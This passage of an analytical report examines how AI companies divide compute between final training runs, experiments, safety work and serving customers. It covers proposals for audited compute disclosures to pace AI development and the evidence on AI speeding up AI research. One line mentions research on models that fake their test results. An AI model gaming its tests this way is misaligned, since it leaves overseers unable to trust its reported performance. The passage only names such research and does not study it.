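Even a more detailed split would be hard to interpret if it covered only a single week. Suppose a flagship run occupies 40 percent of a company's research chips for three months and the company does no other final runs that year. Final runs would then take 40 percent of research compute in any week during those three months and none in other weeks, but 10 percent over the year if the number of chips stays constant.

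Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures. Park suggests that Anthropic publish its definitions with the numbers and that someone rerun its classifier, which sorts the work into categories, on a random sample. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

### Proposals for verified disclosures

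In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents this as a first step toward *pacing*, or deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI.

Part of Lifland's case depends on the difference between experiments and final training runs. If a company delays its final runs but continues its other research, it accumulates better methods that it hasn't yet used, which he calls a software overhang. When the company trains its next model, it can apply all those methods at once, and progress may be sudden. If experiments take most of research compute, as the accounts of OpenAI and the two Chinese companies suggest, most research would continue during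 a delay that covers only final runs.

In Dean and Larsen's proposal for the reports, a company would keep a database of every job, with its GPU-hours and type of chip. It would convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and people and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into categories. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals about every two weeks.

The table gives their categories. The percentages are an illustration they made up, and don't describe any real company.

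| Category | What it includes | Illustrative share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Requests from customers through apps and programming interfaces | 19% |
| Serving customers, with reuse | Requests whose content the company also uses for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Automatic checks for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | Experiments, data generation, training, and running models for this work | 64% |
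| Non-capabilities R&D | Research that does little to make models more capable | 4% |
| Idle | Spares, downtime and new racks | 7% |

In the example, non-capabilities work makes up 5.9 percent of all R&D compute. Dean and Larsen may have chosen this number because it is almost the same as Anthropic's measured share for safety.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is difficult, but they include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much as capabilities research rather than too little, so that limiting it would slow progress. They point out that the simplest robust definition would include everything an AI company does, but they reject it because they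 want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety research, and because access for outside users spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Uses that take little compute can go in either category without much effect on the totals.

The safety share can depend heavily on how it is defined. For example, research on stopping a model from faking its test results makes the model both safer and more useful. If such mixed work takes 10 percent of a company's research compute and purely safety work takes 6 percent, the company could report a safety share of either 6 or 16 percent. Anthropic leaves mixed work out of its safety share, as the proposals would, but treats the result as an underestimate of its safety work. Dean and Larsen would consider the share without mixed work the right number for judging how fast capabilities can advance.

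The dispute matters much less for the overhead ratio, because the flagship run and the experiments used to plan it are both capabilities R&D under any of these definitions. A company could publish the same disclosure whether its final-run share was 10 percent or 50 percent.

The database behind the disclosure would be far more informative. For each research job, it would record the owner, code, datasets, period, and links to any jobs or agents the job started. A company could use those records to add up the compute used by a final run and the experiments behind it.

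Even a small random sample could help auditors estimate the share of research compute used for final runs. Dean and Larsen want each report to describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute. Auditors could instead draw 30 GPU-hours at random from all research and check whether each belonged to a final run. If the true share were 10 percent, the standard error would be about 5.5 percentage points. With 300 GPU-hours it would be 1.7 points, much better than any current estimate from company accounts. The company would not have to reveal what any of the experiments were for.

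### From one flagship run to a company's total

OpenAI in 2024 is a useful test of whether these uses can explain the gap, because estimates exist for both its flagship training run and its total research compute. No comparable public figure exists for the final training run of any of Anthropic's Claude models.

In the table, 100 units is the estimated $390 million cost of GPT-4.5's final run, so OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute is 1,282 units. Most of the entries between these two come from other developers' projects, scaled so that each project's flagship run is 100 units. They show how much compute OpenAI would have used for each purpose if it had worked like those developers, which is a big assumption.

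| Use of compute | Units | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship run | 100 | 100 | GPT-4.5, central estimate |
| Scaling ladder | 1 | 101 | Upper end for DeepSeek LLM and Llama 3, rounded up |
| Ablations | 42 | 143 | SmolLM3 |
| Restarts and debugging | 17 | 160 | SmolLM3 |
| Unreleased models | 10 | 170 | Early OLMo models, by energy |
| Synthetic data | 104 | 274 | Olmo 3, by emissions |
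| Reinforcement learning research | 87 | 361 | Olmo 3 |
| Other final runs | 23 | 384 | OpenAI, central estimate |
| Safety research | 77 | 461 | Anthropic's 6 percent, applied to OpenAI's total |
| Derisking runs | unknown | | Testimony that they were large |
| Evaluation | unknown | | |
| AI agents | unknown | | Probably small in 2024 |
| Idle chips | unknown | | |
| Basic research and work on later models | unknown | | |
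| All unknown entries together | 821 | 1,282 | The remainder |

Some of the entries overlap because safety researchers also do reinforcement learning and run evaluations, so the unknown part could be somewhat larger than 821 units. It could also be much smaller, because SmolLM3 is a limited guide to a company that was trying to extend the frontier, and Ai2 used far more compute on experiments for Olmo 3. If OpenAI's pretraining and mid-training experiments were as compute-heavy as Ai2's, they would take 351 units instead of the 60 in the table for the ladder, ablations and restarts, and the unknown part would shrink to 530 units.

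The cost of GPT-4.5 matters even more. If the model cost $900 million, near the top of the plausible range, OpenAI's total falls to 556 units. The entries with a known basis then add up to about 404 units, even with the light SmolLM3 figures, which leaves about 150 for everything unknown. Three rehearsals at a tenth, a third and half of the flagship's size would use 37 of those units, and 7 percent of research chips sitting idle would account for another 39.

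## Experiments on predicting large runs more cheaply

How much compute a developer needs for experiments depends on how small the experiments can be and still accurately predict a large model's results. Researchers have measured this by making predictions from small runs, then training the large model and comparing its results with the predictions.

### Ai2's model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast benchmark scores for two of Ai2's OLMo 2 models. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Ai2 trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, which makes 16 runs. A size with N parameters therefore takes 6 × N × 360N FLOP, and the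 four sizes together take

2,160 × (sum of N²) = 2,160 × 2.39 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is 3.2 percent of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.3 percent for the larger one and just under 1 percent for the two combined. The "1 percent" in the paper's abstract is the combined figure. For a developer that wanted only the smaller model, the figure would have been 3.2 percent. The target models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest run on the ladder, a much shorter extrapolation than Meta's for Llama 3, which was a factor of 3,800.

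Like Meta, Ai2 first forecast the loss on the correct answers, then converted it to accuracy. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Error, 7 billion | Error, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

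Half of these forecasts are good, but the two for ARC are too far off to be much use. Forecasting from the loss on ordinary web text instead cut the average error for the smaller model from 3.8 to about 2 points, but made the forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag worse. A developer would have to choose between the two methods before knowing which was more accurate.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest that noise in small runs can be used to judge in advance which forecasts to trust. Across ten benchmarks, the error in converting loss to accuracy tended to be larger when the loss fluctuated more at the end of a small run (a correlation of 0.82). Without Winogrande, a very noisy benchmark, the correlation falls to about 0.33.

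The same ladder also gave usable forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model, at 0.45 percent of that model's compute. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. But with a smaller ladder that used only 0.1 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3 to about 12 percent.

### Copying settings from a small model

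Developers also use small runs to choose *hyperparameters*, the settings they fix before training, such as the learning rate. The best learning rate usually changes with the model's width. In a wider layer, each output is a sum of more numbers, so a training step with the same learning rate changes the output more.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) corrects for this with *μP*, a set of rules that scale each layer's starting values and learning rate according to its width. With Adam, a common optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), μP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width. One step then changes the outputs by a similar amount at any width, and the best settings stay roughly the same. Tuning a small model under μP and copying its settings to a large one is called *μTransfer*.

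The largest test was on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters in 467 runs, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion. In billions of parameters and tokens, the cost relative to pretraining was

0.04 × (350 × 4 + 117 × 16) / (6.7 × 300) ≈ 6.5 percent

which the paper rounds up to 7. About a hundred of the runs diverged, meaning that training broke down, so the true cost was lower if the researchers stopped those runs early.

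The compute needed for tuning doesn't depend on the size of the target model. The same search would take 0.002 percent of the compute used to pretrain the Llama 3 flagship, if the settings it found still worked on a model that large. For BERT-large, an older model with 350 million parameters, a similar search took as much compute as pretraining the model once.

The tuned 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model of the same size retrained with the original settings. Its benchmark scores were comparable to those of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the two smaller models also differed in numerical precision and, by mistake, in how they represented word positions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the tuning.

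A smaller experiment on machine translation was better controlled. For the same compute, the researchers could try 5 settings on the full model, which had 40 million parameters, or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 when they tuned the small model and transferred the settings with μTransfer, and 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly. When they copied the small model's settings to the full model without the scaling rules, training diverged.

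*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) supports copying learning rates but casts doubt on the original explanation of why this works. It found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language model training. After that, weight decay keeps the updates comparable across widths. A developer that scales the learning rate correctly but neglects weight decay could therefore copy the wrong settings.

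*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate carried over between widths under μP, but that longer runs needed a lower one. A developer that tunes on short runs has to correct for this and may need some longer runs to measure the effect.

For Muon, a newer optimizer, the evidence is mixed on whether the best learning rate for a small model also works for a larger one. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found the same best learning rate for models from 0.24 to 8 billion parameters. However, the learning rates it tested were spaced a factor of 1.7 to 3 apart, so it could have missed smaller shifts, and the largest model was trained on only 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.16 per parameter. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that the best learning rate shifted more with Muon than with Adam. In one experiment the copied learning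 rate became suboptimal in wide models, but in another it remained nearly optimal because the loss hardly depended on the exact learning rate.

Larger models generally seem to be less sensitive to the exact choice of hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share rose from 7.9 percent for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent for models with 134 million. If this trend continues, developers can do most of their tuning on small models, where a run takes little compute, and use the resulting settings on large models even if they aren't exactly optimal there.

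### Getting several results from one run

Most developers lower the learning rate during training. The common *cosine schedule* lowers it along a smooth curve that ends when the run does. Much of the improvement in loss comes as the rate falls, so the loss halfway through a long run is worse than the final loss of a run half as long. A developer therefore has to train three models from scratch to measure the loss fairly at three lengths.

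*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tests a cheaper method. The developer holds the learning rate constant and saves copies of the model along the way. It then continues training from each copy for a short *cooldown*, in which the rate falls quickly to zero. Suppose the developer wants results at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, and each cooldown takes the last 20 percent of the length. Per parameter, the tokens needed are

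three cosine runs: 10 + 20 + 30 = 60

one shared run with three cooldowns: 24 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 36

The shared part stops at 24 tokens per parameter because the last cooldown covers the remaining 6. The saving is 40 percent. The paper reports a saving of half, which better fits its other method, averaging saved copies of the model instead of cooling down. That method needs only 30 tokens per parameter but gives a slightly higher loss.

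For models with 33 to 360 million parameters, the losses after cooldown almost matched those from separate runs with a cosine learning-rate schedule. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.2 on benchmarks with cooldown and 46.3 with cosine.

The saving grows with the number of training lengths. With lengths of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter and cooldowns of 10 percent, the total falls from 70 tokens per parameter to 29.5. For the model sizes in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the paper estimates that this method could have cut the compute for the experiments from 5.59 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.36 × 10²³. The higher figure is nearly as much as Chinchilla itself used, and far above the 12 percent estimated earlier for the IsoFLOP runs alone. However, that figure assumes the same four lengths for every model size, because DeepMind didn't publish the actual configurations.

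This method saves no compute if a developer needs only one training length per model size. Reflection's ladder for Beam used a constant number of tokens per parameter within each experiment, so sharing training between its runs may have saved little compute.

### Using models that already exist

Another way to save compute is to fit a scaling law to models that someone else has trained. *Skaling* (2026), for example, fits a new formula to 302 runs from an existing collection. Those runs took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the estimate for the Llama 3 ladder.

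*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analyzed benchmark scores from about 100 public models from many developers. A small number of underlying abilities explained most of the differences in scores, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into those abilities. These patterns made it possible to predict from small models some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large ones, and to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests.

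These forecasts only require evaluating public models, not training new ones. But a developer with a new recipe would still have to train a few models of its own, because it can't learn how efficient the recipe is from public models.

### Choosing training data

Data is harder to test than the learning rate because there are so many candidate datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three random seeds for each run, but cut most of the repeats short. They wanted to predict how the datasets would rank for models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

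Ranking datasets by the results of models with 150 million parameters gave the right order for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, so each of these small runs took about 2.3 percent as much compute as a target run. Testing all 25 datasets this way would take 56 percent as much compute as a target run.

Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. In principle, extrapolation should help when one dataset overtakes another as models grow. The datasets' curves often appeared to cross, but Magnusson and colleagues had trouble separating real crossings from noise.

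A better measure of success saved far more compute. When the researchers compared the probability that models gave to the correct answers, as Meta did for Llama 3, they could use runs with 0.01 percent of the target's compute to rank over 80 percent of pairs correctly on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests. Twenty-five such runs would take 0.25 percent of the target run's compute. The method didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks, where predictions remained close to guessing.

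DataDecide is the most direct test of whether small runs lead to the right decision, but the larger models it tried to predict were still small. The Llama 3 flagship used about 60,000 times as much compute as one of them. Repeating the test at that scale would mean training 25 flagships, one on each dataset, which nobody can afford.

Reflection's final run for Beam repeated some datasets many times. A small model trained on the same mix would repeat them much less, so the test would miss the effects of repetition. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection shrank the datasets for the smaller models so that they made about as many passes through each source as the flagship. This made the tests more realistic without lengthening the runs.

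### Where small runs mislead

Loss is the easiest result to forecast. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted scaling laws to a ladder and then trained models with up to about ten times as much compute as the ladder's largest runs. The predicted loss was off by an average of 0.32 percent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolated further, from models with 14 and 30 million parameters to models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent on the runs used for the fit.

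An 8 percent error in loss is large, although the second paper concludes that its law transfers cleanly. If a model has a loss of 2.5 and a floor of 1.7, and the part above the floor falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, an error of 0.32 percent corresponds to about 7 percent of compute. That is close to the 5 percent that Reflection treats as possible noise. An error of 8 percent corresponds to more than a factor of four in compute. Comparisons between two recipes may be more accurate, since some of the error is likely to affect both.

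Lourie and colleagues show why long extrapolations go wrong. They fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 small runs each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because small runs give little information about the curve's floor. Adding a run closer to the target can reduce this error, but that run may take more compute than all the others combined.

Benchmark scores are less predictable than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a previous study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 percent). On others, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

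The 39 percent comes from one set of models and shouldn't be read as a general success rate. On the BoolQ task, a set of small models showed no trend, but models that covered a wider range of losses showed a clearer one, which is a reason to train larger test models.

Ai2 had this problem with multiple-choice questions. Its successful forecasts were for tests that scored each possible answer separately. When the prompt listed all the options and the model had to pick a letter, the ladder models did no better than chance. Ai2 could forecast these scores only by using about the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's target run and the first quarter of the larger model's. Its MMLU forecasts were then within half a point of the actual scores.

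Those early parts required no extra compute, because Ai2 was training the models anyway. But a developer that wants such a forecast before committing to a flagship needs to train a separate model. The 7-billion-parameter model began to improve quickly on multiple choice after about 70,000 of its 928,000 steps. Reaching that point took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the compute of the whole ladder.

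Better measures can make earlier forecasts possible. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used proxy metrics from the first 80,000 training steps, about 6 percent of the run, to predict accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from the loss. A developer could use this method to stop a disappointing run early, but would still have to start the run.

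Prediction failures are hardest to catch when the value of an improvement depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The benefit of several later refinements to the transformer, tested together, did not grow with scale in this way.

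Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers and to Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data, both of which help more as models grow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to published results, had concluded that changes in scaling exponents contributed very little.

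Gundlach and colleagues have the more direct evidence, because they trained the competing designs under similar conditions. Their 88 percent figure is much less certain than the gap they measured, because their models had at most 29 million parameters and they had to extrapolate very far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large scales, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to those scales because compute was growing.

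A developer risks rejecting a good idea after a small test. Suppose a change makes training 2 percent less efficient at 10²¹ FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.05. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the change would make training 55 percent more efficient. A tenfold increase in compute improves its relative efficiency by only 12 percent, which is hard to distinguish from noise of around 5 percent, so the developer needs tests spanning several orders of magnitude.

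### Do cheaper tests reduce total spending?

If a new method cuts the compute per test by 40 percent, total compute falls only if the developer runs fewer than 1.67 times as many tests. That probably depends on what the developer is testing. Once a developer has a good enough learning rate, there is little reason to keep searching, so μTransfer should save compute. Developers are much less likely to run out of data and architecture ideas to test, so they may use the compute they save on those tests to run more of them.

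Researchers who develop methods that need less compute often expect people to run more experiments with them. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* presents more frequent scaling studies of data mixes and new architectures as a benefit of its method. Lourie and colleagues used 1,535 small runs to settle one question about where to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. By their conversion rates, those runs together took less compute than five runs of a billion-parameter model. A developer could do many studies like this with the compute it now uses for large ablations.

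Ai2's records come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Ai2 published its model ladders in 2024 and DataDecide in April 2025, before it released Olmo 3. Its development compute rose about tenfold between the early OLMo models and Olmo 3, while the compute for final runs rose by only about half. This shows that a developer can know how to test with less compute and still use far more compute on experiments, though it doesn't show that the smaller tests caused the increase.

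Lourie and colleagues say experiments are expensive because small ones are unreliable, and they hope better methods will lower the cost. That could happen for a team with a fixed list of questions to answer. But a company that has already reserved its chips has little reason to leave them idle when a test needs less compute, so in the short run it will probably use the freed compute for more experiments or a larger final run.

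## How the share changes as flagship runs grow

If a developer built the same scaling ladder for every flagship run, using 10²³ FLOP in total, the ladder would take 10 percent as much compute as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 0.01 percent as much as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the experiments instead grow in proportion to the flagship run, their share stays constant, and if the developer also runs more of them, the share rises.

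### A ladder that grows with the flagship

Suppose each run on the top rung uses 1/K of the flagship's compute, so that K is the extrapolation factor. Every rung has m runs, and each run uses g times as much compute as a run on the rung below. Then

overhead ratio = (m/K) × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) ≈ (m/K) × g/(g − 1)

With six runs per rung, K = 1,000 and rungs a factor of 3 apart, the overhead ratio is 0.9 percent for a flagship of any size. A developer that starts every ladder from the same tiny model needs more rungs for a bigger flagship, but the lowest rungs add almost nothing to the total.

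The choice of extrapolation factor, K, has mattered more to the overhead ratio than the size of the flagship. Llama 3 had a far lower ratio than the much smaller Chinchilla, mainly because Meta extrapolated by a factor of thousands. DeepSeek did the same, and DeepSeek LLM's ratio was nearly as low as Llama 3's, even though the model didn't take much more compute to train than Chinchilla.

### A toy model of how far to extrapolate

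A simple model shows what might determine K. It is a toy, and no developer is known to decide this way.

A larger K makes the ladder cheaper but the forecast less reliable. The ladder costs b/K of the flagship's compute, where b = m × g/(g − 1). A misjudged recipe wastes some of the flagship's compute too. Near the best setting the loss hardly changes, so the waste grows with the square of the error. If the error grows by the same amount with every tenfold extrapolation, it is proportional to ln K, and

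total cost = b/K + a(ln K)²

as a fraction of flagship compute. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest choice:

K ln K = b/(2a)

Llama 3's figures give a rough value for a. Meta extrapolated by a factor of 3,800, and Czech and colleagues estimated that Meta wasted about 6.5 percent of the flagship's compute. Dividing 0.065 by (ln 3,800)² gives a ≈ 0.001. With the same six runs per rung and factor of 3 between rungs, b is 9, so K ln K = 4,500 and the best K is about 690.

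| K | Ladder | Waste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0% | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| 690 | 1.3% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| 3,800 | 0.2% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 8.6% |

Any K between about 300 and 2,000 is less than one percentage point worse than the best value, so developers could reasonably choose quite different ladders. The evidence for the value of *a* is weak because it comes from a single case, in which much of the error came from where Meta placed its runs and how it fitted them.

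The flagship's size cancels out only because a and b are the same at every scale. That is true only if the developer needs as many runs per rung for a huge flagship as for a small one, and if a tenfold extrapolation from 10²⁶ FLOP is no riskier than one from 10²³ FLOP.

Both assumptions could fail. A company that trained a flagship last year can, in effect, use that run as a very high rung without running it again, which makes errors smaller and favors a ladder that uses less compute. But some improvements only matter at scale. Epoch AI cites multi-query attention, a way to save memory that looked unimportant in 2019 tests on small models but became crucial for large ones. If problems like this made *a* ten times larger, the best *K* would fall to about 98 and the ladder would use 9 percent as much compute as the flagship.

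The toy model also leaves out ablations, which took far more compute than the ladder at every open project with good records. The number of ablations a developer runs depends on how many ideas its researchers have and how worthwhile it is to test them.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists measure this trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which is how much a company shifts from researchers to compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by choosing experiments better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers help little without more compute.

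Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. σ was 2.58 in the version of their model that measured compute in FLOP, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes, but −0.10 in the version that measured it in near-frontier experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

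They define the number of near-frontier experiments as

x × research compute / training compute

where x is the benefit of being able to extrapolate from smaller runs. If a developer can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of the flagship, x is 1,000. Their research compute excludes the training runs themselves, so apart from x the formula is just the overhead ratio.

The two versions disagree because a FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, but flagship runs grew so fast that an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size became more expensive. Companies also spent a growing part of their budgets on compute.

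The overhead ratio depends heavily on what researchers need as the flagship run grows. Suppose the run grows tenfold while staff and prices stay the same. If each researcher needs a fixed number of FLOP, experiment compute doesn't change and the ratio falls to a tenth. If each researcher needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, experiment compute also grows tenfold and the ratio stays constant. In that case, the ratio rises only when there are more researchers, and falls when x improves.

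The data can't show which of these happened. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their second regression. The near-zero result mainly shows that headcount hardly varied with relative prices once they controlled for training compute.

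The ratio of one third is doubtful. It compares OpenAI's $1 billion of "research" compute with its $3 billion of "training" compute, but much of what OpenAI calls training probably consists of experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's other research cost about nine times as much as its final runs, a ratio nearly 30 times as high. A constant error would not affect σ, but nobody knows whether the error was constant.

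Theory published since then doesn't predict a share either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes between compute for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training, and notes that a shortage of any of them could slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on AI labor and leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research.

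### Have near-frontier experiments kept pace?

Davidson, whose summary of the debate Whitfill and Wu cite, argues from history that near-frontier experiments can't be much of a bottleneck. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world has enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments than it did ten years ago. If progress in algorithms depended on those experiments, it should have slowed.

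Individual companies may still have kept these experiments in proportion to their flagship runs. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run. But this argument applies only to a single company. Fewer companies can now afford such experiments, and they share less of what they learn. Another objection is that companies have expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, so a flagship run takes a larger share of it than in OpenAI's early years.

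In 2024, OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion on research apart from final training runs. That would pay for over 11,000 experiments at a thousandth of GPT-4.5's cost, but only about 116 at a tenth. OpenAI could test almost any idea its researchers had at the smaller scale, but would have had to choose carefully at the larger one, especially as it needed much of the money for other things. Davidson's argument is therefore fairly convincing if a thousandth of the flagship counts as near-frontier, but much less so for ideas that need a test at a tenth.

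### Does AI labor need more compute to match?

AI agents that write code and run experiments add to research labor without adding staff. If labor and compute are complements, developers that use these agents should want more compute for experiments. The best evidence on how much AI has sped up research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026.

METR's main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training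 compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

Tadepalli objects that ruling out training compute doesn't rule out compute for experiments. Suppose AI multiplies labor by k in Greenblatt's equation. If chips have a constant price, it pays to keep buying them until research compute has also grown by a factor of k. The speedup is

k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k

On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of it comes from labor and 45 percent from compute. Dividing METR's 80 percent in this proportion gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for compute.

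The result is sensitive to the price of extra compute. If its marginal cost rises by a factor of 1 + r with each doubling, the best response to k times as much labor is to multiply compute by k^c, where

c = 0.55 / (0.55 + log₂(1 + r))

If the cost rises 2.5 times with each doubling, c is about 0.29. A fourfold increase in labor would then justify only about 50 percent more compute, and AI would get 80 percent of the combined credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, also gives 2.5 as the factor at which METR's figure would be right.

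Part of this dispute is over how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI made them worth buying, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. The overhead ratio depends only on whether Anthropic used the extra compute, regardless of what gets the credit.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the same acceleration without any extra compute. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this report. Because capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, she reasons that progress in algorithms would have to become about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that compute stays on its old path. Under these assumptions, the speed of progress in algorithms grows only with the square root of labor, so AI must have multiplied labor by 4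 to 9, and perhaps by 10 today because the easiest improvements are gone.

With Tadepalli's proportional increase in compute, multiplying labor by 2 or 3 would be enough. If flagship runs kept growing at their earlier rate, the overhead ratio would also double or triple, whereas in Cotra's account it needn't change.

Anthropic staff informally report that internal models multiply their output by about 12, which fits Cotra's account better, but such reports are poor evidence. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that an earlier model had sped up staff even fourfold.

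Anthropic's accounts are a better test. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, by You's estimate, and in the first half of 2026 it was 3.8 times its level a year earlier. Total spending therefore stayed close to its earlier trend while research accelerated. Research compute could have risen well above its own trend only by taking a much larger share of the total.

Research's share of Anthropic's compute spending seems to have grown only slightly, from about 60 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures from leaks, to at least two thirds in the first half of 2026, according to Downing. An increase from 60 to 67 percent puts research compute about 11 percent above trend, which would speed up software progress by 5 percent under Greenblatt's equation. Even if Anthropic had stopped serving customers and used all its compute for research, research compute would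 have been 67 percent above trend, well short of double.

So Anthropic had a good reason to buy compute in proportion to its AI labor, as Tadepalli argues, but probably couldn't do so. This is consistent with a steeply rising cost of extra compute and suggests that AI deserves more credit than the 44 percent he gives it. The test is imperfect because the two research shares come from different sources, spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, and Anthropic's compute might have grown more slowly than before without AI.

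METR may already know how the share changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it had access to training compute in each area of research. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR publicly concluded that there was no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year. This could mean that research doesn't need much more compute or that Anthropic expects to have it.

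### OpenAI from 2024 to 2025

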